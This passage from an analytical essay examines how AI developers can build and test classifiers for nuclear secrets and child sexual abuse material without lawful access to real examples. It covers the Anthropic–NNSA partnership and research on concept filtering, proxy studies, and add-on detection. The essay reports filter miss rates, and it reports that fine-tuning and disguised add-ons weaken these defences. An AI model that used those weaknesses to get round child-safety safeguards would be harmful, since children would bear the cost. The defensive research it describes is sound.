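A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 was a more direct threat. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that act without human involvement, but the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. On February 27, the administration ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). The Defense Secretary also designated the company a supply-chain risk.

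The order affected agencies well beyond the Pentagon. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports that Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an NNSA weapons laboratory with nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". Agencies had six months to phase out the technology.

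It is unclear how the review affected the classifier. Running Claude in a government facility to test it is plainly a use of Anthropic's technology, so the order appears to cover the red teaming. Anthropic could keep running the finished classifier on its own servers without government involvement, but it would no longer receive new guidance. The indicators would become outdated as models improved and users changed their behaviour, and nobody with access to the secrets would check the labels for a new version.

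The joint work on the classifier may already have been largely complete before the dispute. In a statement about the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for using AI in science, Anthropic listed the classifier among its past projects with the department and said it hoped to expand their arrangements. But the February 2026 system card still described the NNSA's evaluations of new models in the present tense.

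According to the law firm HSF Kramer, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September 2026, and it was still in force in mid-November. The designation is separate from the order to civilian agencies, so if Anthropic got the designation overturned in court, that alone would not restore the NNSA partnership.

### What a laboratory or contractor could supply

An AI company needs people who know nuclear secrets to tell it what its classifier should look for and to measure reliably how often the classifier misses that material. The Anthropic project provided the guidance. A national laboratory could provide the measurement by testing the classifier on conversations that the company never sees.

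The company would send the laboratory a copy of its classifier. Weapons specialists would write several thousand realistic conversations, some containing classified information, and run the classifier on them inside a secure facility. An official would check that the results revealed nothing secret and release a few numbers, such as a detection rate of 91%. A hotline's secret test set for abuse-image classifiers would work in much the same way.

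The laboratory could also tell the company, in general terms, what the missed conversations had in common, as long as officials approved the wording. It would have to withhold the results for individual conversations, because they might help someone work out what the specialists considered dangerous. It should also limit how often a company can resubmit a slightly altered classifier, so that the company can't tune it to the secret test.

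Suitable computers are becoming easier to find. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment, built with Amazon Web Services, for Restricted Data classified up to Secret. The announcement describes it as part of the agency's digital modernization, not as a service for testing AI. But a laboratory might be able to use it to run a large classifier without first building its own computing cluster, provided the test contained nothing above Secret.

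The government owns the three main weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, but private contractors operate them. The laboratories already work with companies under standard agreements. Anthropic calls its arrangement with the NNSA a formal partnership but doesn't name the type of agreement.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What it suits | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) | Both sides can contribute, but the laboratory can't give the company money | Developing indicators and a classifier together | The two sides must negotiate rights to the results |
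| Strategic Partnership Project | The company, normally at full cost | Testing a finished classifier | The laboratory may not compete directly with private firms |
| Government contract with a cleared private firm | The NNSA | Writing synthetic prompts and checking labels | The firm works for the NNSA, not the AI company |

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) suits work like Anthropic's, because both sides contributed expertise. Federal law lets a laboratory provide staff, equipment and intellectual property under a CRADA, and lets the partners keep new results confidential for up to five years. Confidentiality would protect a company's methods, but it would also delay sharing them with competitors unless the agreement provided for sharing.

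A Strategic Partnership Project is closer to buying a service. The laboratory should easily satisfy the rule against competing with private firms, because no ordinary testing company is allowed to hold a collection of weapons secrets. The laboratory could be reluctant to report a poor result if the AI company pays for the work, but the NNSA could reduce that pressure by setting the test and publishing a minimum standard.

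None of these agreements removes the need for clearances or for an official review of whatever leaves the secure facility.

AI companies can't use private contractors as easily for nuclear work as for biology. Anthropic developed some of its biological tests with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science and published the scores. A firm staffed by former weapons designers would need the NNSA to approve the project and the use of the information before it could offer an equivalent nuclear service, because of the need-to-know rule.

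The NNSA could instead hire the firm and make the approved results available to every AI company. One team could maintain a shared list of indicators and a shared secret test, which would be cheaper than repeating Anthropic's year of red teaming for each developer and would make the scores comparable. But every company would then depend on the same test, so a mistake in it would weaken all of their classifiers.

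A company in a dispute with the government would have few alternatives. It couldn't avoid the February 2026 order by moving its project from Livermore to Los Alamos, because the order covered every agency. It also couldn't use a private contractor without the government's agreement.

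## Whether a company can build a good classifier without the restricted material

A company that gets no help from a hotline, a vendor or a government laboratory has to build its classifier from lawful material. The argument that it can't do this well has three premises:

1. A good classifier needs real restricted examples.
2. The company may not lawfully use those examples.
3. No lawful substitute is good enough.

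If all three premises are true, the company has to depend on someone with legal authority to hold the material. For abuse images, the law largely settles the second premise, except for hashes and perhaps embeddings. The other two are engineering claims, and there is less published evidence for them than their frequent repetition suggests.

### Does a classifier need real examples?

Kale and colleagues assert that "accurate classifiers require offender data" but don't cite an experiment that shows it. Some of them work at Thorn, so the claim suits their employer's business, but Thorn also has more experience of the problem than almost anyone else.

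Their reason is plausible. People who write guidelines and test prompts may not know how offenders behave. OpenAI's 2022 moderation experiments are consistent with this, since real texts about self-harm helped far more than synthetic ones.

A developer almost by definition needs real examples to test whether a classifier detects the restricted material. Whether the developer also needs them for training depends on how good the substitutes are.

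Even a classifier trained on many real abuse images can't always distinguish minors from adults, because a picture often doesn't show whether someone is 17 or 19.

### A general-purpose model with a written policy

The simplest substitute is a model that classifies content using a written policy, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does, but can also handle images. Such a model has already learned from ordinary material what children and sexual content look like.

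Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested half of this task in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They compared more than 20 automated ways to find pictures of children, with the aim of removing every such picture from an image generator's training data. They used about 10,000 labelled pictures from a web dataset called CC3M and about 2,000 from another, LAION-Face. Some methods estimated ages from faces, while others asked a general-purpose model, such as LLaVA, a question about the picture.

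| What the best method used | CC3M: children caught | CC3M: other pictures wrongly flagged | LAION-Face: children caught | LAION-Face: other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Image only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Image and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% | 92.4% | 13.3% |

LLaVA gave the best image-only result on CC3M when the researchers asked it whether the picture contained a child. A longer prompt that defined the word "child" did no better, so a more careful policy doesn't always make a better classifier. LLaVA is small and old, and current models would probably do better.

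The reported detection rate also depends on the choice of test pictures. Creţu and colleagues note that another team reported a 99% detection rate for a similar model, but that team had left out drawings and counted only pictures whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family".

A model that classifies content by reading a policy should catch images that plainly show what the policy describes. It is less dependable when a human reviewer would draw on experience with the material, such as when judging a cropped image, an image of an older teenager or a phrase that only investigators recognize.

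### Separate detectors for minors and for sexual content

A company can also train one detector on ordinary pictures of children and another on adult pornography, and flag an image only when both give a positive result. Neither detector needs abuse images for training, but privacy laws restrict how companies collect children's pictures.

Even this approach may need outside help, because collections of adult pornography can contain abuse images. Before using the adult pornography they gathered for *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) ran Thorn's detection software over it and removed whatever it flagged.

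The figures for child detectors allow a rough estimate of how a combined system might perform. If the child detector catches 93.9% of children, a sexual-content detector catches 95% of sexual content (an assumed figure), and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair would catch about 89% of abuse images.

False positives are the bigger problem. A properly working detector for sexual content flags all lawful adult pornography, so only the child detector can prevent a false flag. If it wrongly flagged 35% of adults, as the most thorough method did with ordinary CC3M pictures, 10,000 lawful pornographic images would produce 3,500 false flags. The image-only method would produce about 1,090.

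Those rates might not hold for abuse images, because the researchers measured them on everyday pictures. Many child detectors look for faces, and Creţu and colleagues point out that abuse images may not show one. A combined system can also wrongly flag a picture in which the child and the nudity are unrelated, such as a child standing in front of a nude painting. Medical photographs of children cause similar errors.

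A combined system should therefore find clear cases involving young children, and it would suit a service that bans all sexual images. It would struggle on a site that allows adult pornography, where the company most needs to tell a 15-year-old from a 20-year-old. Thorn retrains its classifier on this kind of mistake, which suggests that real examples help reduce it, though Thorn hasn't published how much they help.

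### Prompt classifiers and synthetic prompts

The second premise is much weaker for text. The federal image statutes don't cover words alone, so a company may generally keep the requests its users type and train a classifier on them. Kale and colleagues also recommend joining data-sharing programmes such as the Tech Coalition's Lantern, which would show a company how offenders phrase requests on other services.

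Before launch there are no real requests to learn from, so developers have a model write synthetic ones. These can teach a classifier to distinguish, say, a request for abuse material from a worried parent's question. But they won't include code words that are unknown to the developers and missing from the model's training data, and a test set written by the same model will omit them too.

A prompt classifier can stop a request before any illegal image exists. But it can't check a photograph that a user uploads without any text, or detect when a generator's output goes beyond what the user asked for. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine et al., 2026) cites research suggesting that even unmodified image generators could produce abuse images unintentionally.

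Text can leave out much of what an image shows. In the results above, a language model that read only the captions missed about a third of the children in one dataset and two-fifths in the other. A prompt classifier should do better, because someone requesting a picture usually has to describe it, but it still makes sense to check the image as well.

### Children in glasses and blondes in glasses

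Researchers who can't lawfully work with abuse images often study a harmless combination of concepts instead. Creţu's team chose a child wearing glasses. They trained image generators from scratch on CC3M (2.3 million pictures) and LAION-Face (34.3 million). They then trained matching generators on the same data with images of children removed, and asked people to judge whether the outputs showed a child in glasses.

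The 94% figure that Redmiles gave Mithani is the filter's detection rate on CC3M. The same filter caught only 87% on LAION-Face. The team estimated that at least 9,800 pictures of children remained in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face.

All the filtered generators could still produce a child wearing glasses. The team measured the difficulty by the number of requests someone would need for a 95% chance of at least one success. The filtered CC3M generator needed 12 requests, which implies that each had a 22% to 24% chance of working. The filtered LAION-Face generator needed 9. The unfiltered generators needed only slightly fewer requests.

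Filtering did, however, make it much harder to generate pictures of young children. People judged the children in pictures from the unfiltered generators to be about 7 or 8 years old on average, and those from the filtered generators to be about 15. Many of the pictures counted as successes therefore showed teenagers, though a 15-year-old is still a minor in law.

The pictures that the filter missed probably explain why the generators could still draw children. The team also tested a generator on something that could not have been in its training data, a Pokémon character that appeared after the training. They tried 20 descriptions of the character, five times each, and never got it, but they did after training the generator further on 200 pictures. Anyone can do such training on a model whose weights are public, so the team concluded that filtering gives those models no protection.

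Kale and colleagues tested whether a generator could combine two features that it had only seen apart. They trained small generators on celebrity portraits, using 4,000 pictures of blonde people without glasses and up to 4,000 of people with glasses and other hair colours. No training picture showed a blonde person in glasses, but the generators produced some. The rate depended sharply on the number of pictures with glasses:

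- with 750, about 0.1% of the outputs showed the combination;
- with 1,000, about 1.5% did.

In a second version with black hair, a more direct way of steering the generator produced the combination 9% of the time after 64 pictures with glasses and 27% of the time after 250.

These experiments are evidence that removing every abuse image from the training data does not make an output classifier unnecessary. A generator that has learned about children and about adult sexual content separately may be able to combine them, even if developers filter out nearly all of one or the other.

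Neither experiment shows how easily a generator would produce CSAM. Glasses are a small addition to a face, while an abuse image involves bodies, poses and often several people. Creţu's team chose glasses because, like nudity, they can affect how recognizable a person is and whether that person looks like a child. The team acknowledges that it can't confirm the comparison. The generators were also far smaller than commercial ones, although the team expects a generator trained on more data to produce the combination more easily.

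The experiments provide even less evidence about classifiers. They show what a generator can combine, but neither team trained a detector on a harmless substitute and then tested it on abuse images. Mai and colleagues write that a detector of abusive models might work on proxies but fail on the real material, because models may represent that material differently or because offenders may customize their models in ways the proxies don't imitate.

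Mai's team suggests that authorized organizations repeat proxy studies on real material once the British testing defence is working. The Polish researchers who tested their classifier remotely had already combined proxy data with controlled access to abuse images, but a company would need a partner to provide that access.

### Inspecting a model without generating images

Some newer methods look for models made to produce CSAM rather than for the images themselves. Many offenders use a LoRA, a small add-on file that adapts an image generator to a particular subject. Websites that host LoRAs need to know which ones are made to produce CSAM, but in the United States, generating images to find out is legally risky.

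Suriyakumar and colleagues developed a method called Gaussian probing. They load the add-on into its generator and feed in random noise instead of a prompt. They record the activity in a few of the generator's layers as it processes the noise, and stop before it produces a picture. They then average these recordings over many noise samples and train a simple classifier to recognize which averages come from harmful add-ons.

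This team tested its method on real CSAM add-ons. Authorized organizations kept the files, and the researchers say they never possessed them. The team compared these add-ons with around 1,000 ordinary and adult ones from the hosting site Civitai, for three image generators.

| Generator | CSAM add-ons | Caught | Highest miss rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) | Ordinary add-ons wrongly flagged |
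|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | All | 15% | Under 1% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | All | 8% | Under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | All | 4% | 4.21% |

The fourth column is calculated from the sample sizes and shows why the perfect scores need caution. The researchers warn against reading them as near-perfect detection in practice. Because of computing and security limits, they used only 4 noise samples for FLUX instead of 512, which may explain some of the extra false flags.

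The classifier also flagged roughly 2% to 4% of the adult add-ons. Some of those flags could be correct, since a file on a public site may have been trained on abuse images without anyone noticing. On a site with 100,000 add-ons, 100 of them made for CSAM, even a 1% false positive rate would produce about 1,000 false flags, so people would still have to investigate the flagged files.

The results partly support the first premise, because this classifier learned from real examples, but it needed very few. A cruder method that used the add-ons' raw numbers did much worse with the same examples, so the better technique partly made up for having so few.

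Africa's team, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to do without real examples altogether. Its method reads the add-on file and never runs the generator. An add-on changes each affected layer by a table of numbers, Δ*W*. In the simplest case,

Δ*W* = γ*wa*ᵀ

where *a* determines when the change takes effect, *w* is what the add-on contributes to the picture, and γ is the strength of the effect. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition recovers the direction of *w*, whatever the strength. The team joins these directions from several layers into one long list and trains a simple classifier on it.

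To train the classifier, the team made harmless add-ons, including 300 trained on computer-generated faces of children, youths and adults. The classifier separated the three age groups with an AUROC of 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gaussian probing scored 0.967 on the same task. As the team added more children's pictures to an add-on's training data, the classifier's confidence that the add-on concerned children rose steadily.

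Africa and colleagues also ran the classifier on 627 add-ons unrelated to age, such as birds and landscapes. It made no confident false identifications, though the true rate could be as high as about 0.5%. It also made none on 100 add-ons of faces without age labels. When the team built add-ons that concealed what they had learned, the score for age fell to 0.83 overall but stayed at 0.96 for children.

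These results are impressive for a classifier developed without any illegal material, but they address only part of the problem. An add-on trained on images of children could be meant for illustrating picture books. To identify add-ons made for abuse, the classifier would also have to detect sexual content, and the team has not tested it on add-ons that combine the two. The team also acknowledges that success on harmless substitutes doesn't guarantee success on CSAM.

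An obvious next step is to run this classifier on the add-ons that Suriyakumar's partners hold. This would directly test the third premise by showing how well a detector built entirely from lawful substitutes finds real examples.

A company could use these two methods to check add-ons that customers upload, but they don't show whether a particular picture is illegal. Neither replaces a classifier for prompts, uploads or outputs.

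### New methods, or better use of existing ones?

Kale and colleagues argue that preventing AI-generated CSAM requires new approaches to AI safety, because existing ones assume that developers can see the data, prompt the model for harmful content and share a benchmark. Gaussian probing is a good example of such an approach. Some of the same researchers helped design it for a case where the usual test would be a crime.

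Kale's team also describes the opposing view, that companies should apply existing methods more strongly and consistently. On this view, cleaning datasets, filtering content, testing models and monitoring them after release are useful against many harms, and child safety may not need anything fundamentally different. Kale's team answers that the legal and ethical restrictions add serious obstacles, which "in some cases" require entirely new techniques. Because that claim is limited to some cases, the two sides are closer than they first appear.

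Some of the team's own observations support the opposing view. The team reports that hosting platforms enforce their bans on abusive models unevenly, that third-party platforms do less red teaming, and that companies mostly remove harmful models only after someone flags them. More effort would improve all three problems without a scientific breakthrough.

Existing methods help least with models that people run on their own computers. According to Kale's team, most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-source models, and users can remove the filters from these models. No company monitors the prompts or outputs, so a better classifier would not help. New methods matter most here, including ways to screen add-ons before a site publishes them and to make models resist harmful retraining.

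A company with a closed chatbot or image generator controls every prompt and output, and it can already combine hash matching, a model that applies a written policy, a prompt classifier and a vendor's image classifier. Using all of these well would probably protect more children than waiting for a new technique.

Changing the law might make new techniques unnecessary, because developers could then use the ordinary ones. Kale's team replies that legal and technical work have to go together. For classifiers, though, access does seem to be a large part of the difficulty, since Thorn already trains image classifiers on abuse images using existing methods.

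This evidence supports only part of the three-premise argument's conclusion. A company can build a useful first classifier from lawful material, especially for text and for clear cases in images. But it can't measure on its own how often that classifier misses new abuse images, and it will have trouble improving the classifier on images where the person's age is ambiguous. It needs outside help with both tasks.

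### Are the premises weaker for nuclear text?

The claim that a company may not use real examples is weaker for nuclear text than for child sexual abuse material, because the Atomic Energy Act doesn't punish mere possession. But the company doesn't have the nuclear secrets to use as examples.

Whether a classifier needs real examples depends on what it has to detect. A classifier that flags users who seem to be working on a weapon can use the subject, the stated purpose and the pattern of questions, none of which has to be secret. A classifier that decides whether an answer reveals a real weapons secret would need examples of real secrets, or at least labels from someone who knows them.

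Substitutes also work better for text than for images, because a synthetic conversation about enrichment can closely resemble a real one, while a harmless picture of a child in glasses is very different from an abuse image. Officials can supply risk indicators too, as the NNSA did for Anthropic, but the test of that classifier used synthetic prompts, so it has the same weakness as other proxy results.

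In one respect, though, the argument is stronger for nuclear text. Anyone can understand a description of what an abuse image shows, so a company can write a fairly complete policy without seeing one. An unclassified policy on nuclear weapons has to leave out the details that make some questions dangerous, and uncleared staff can't tell what is missing.
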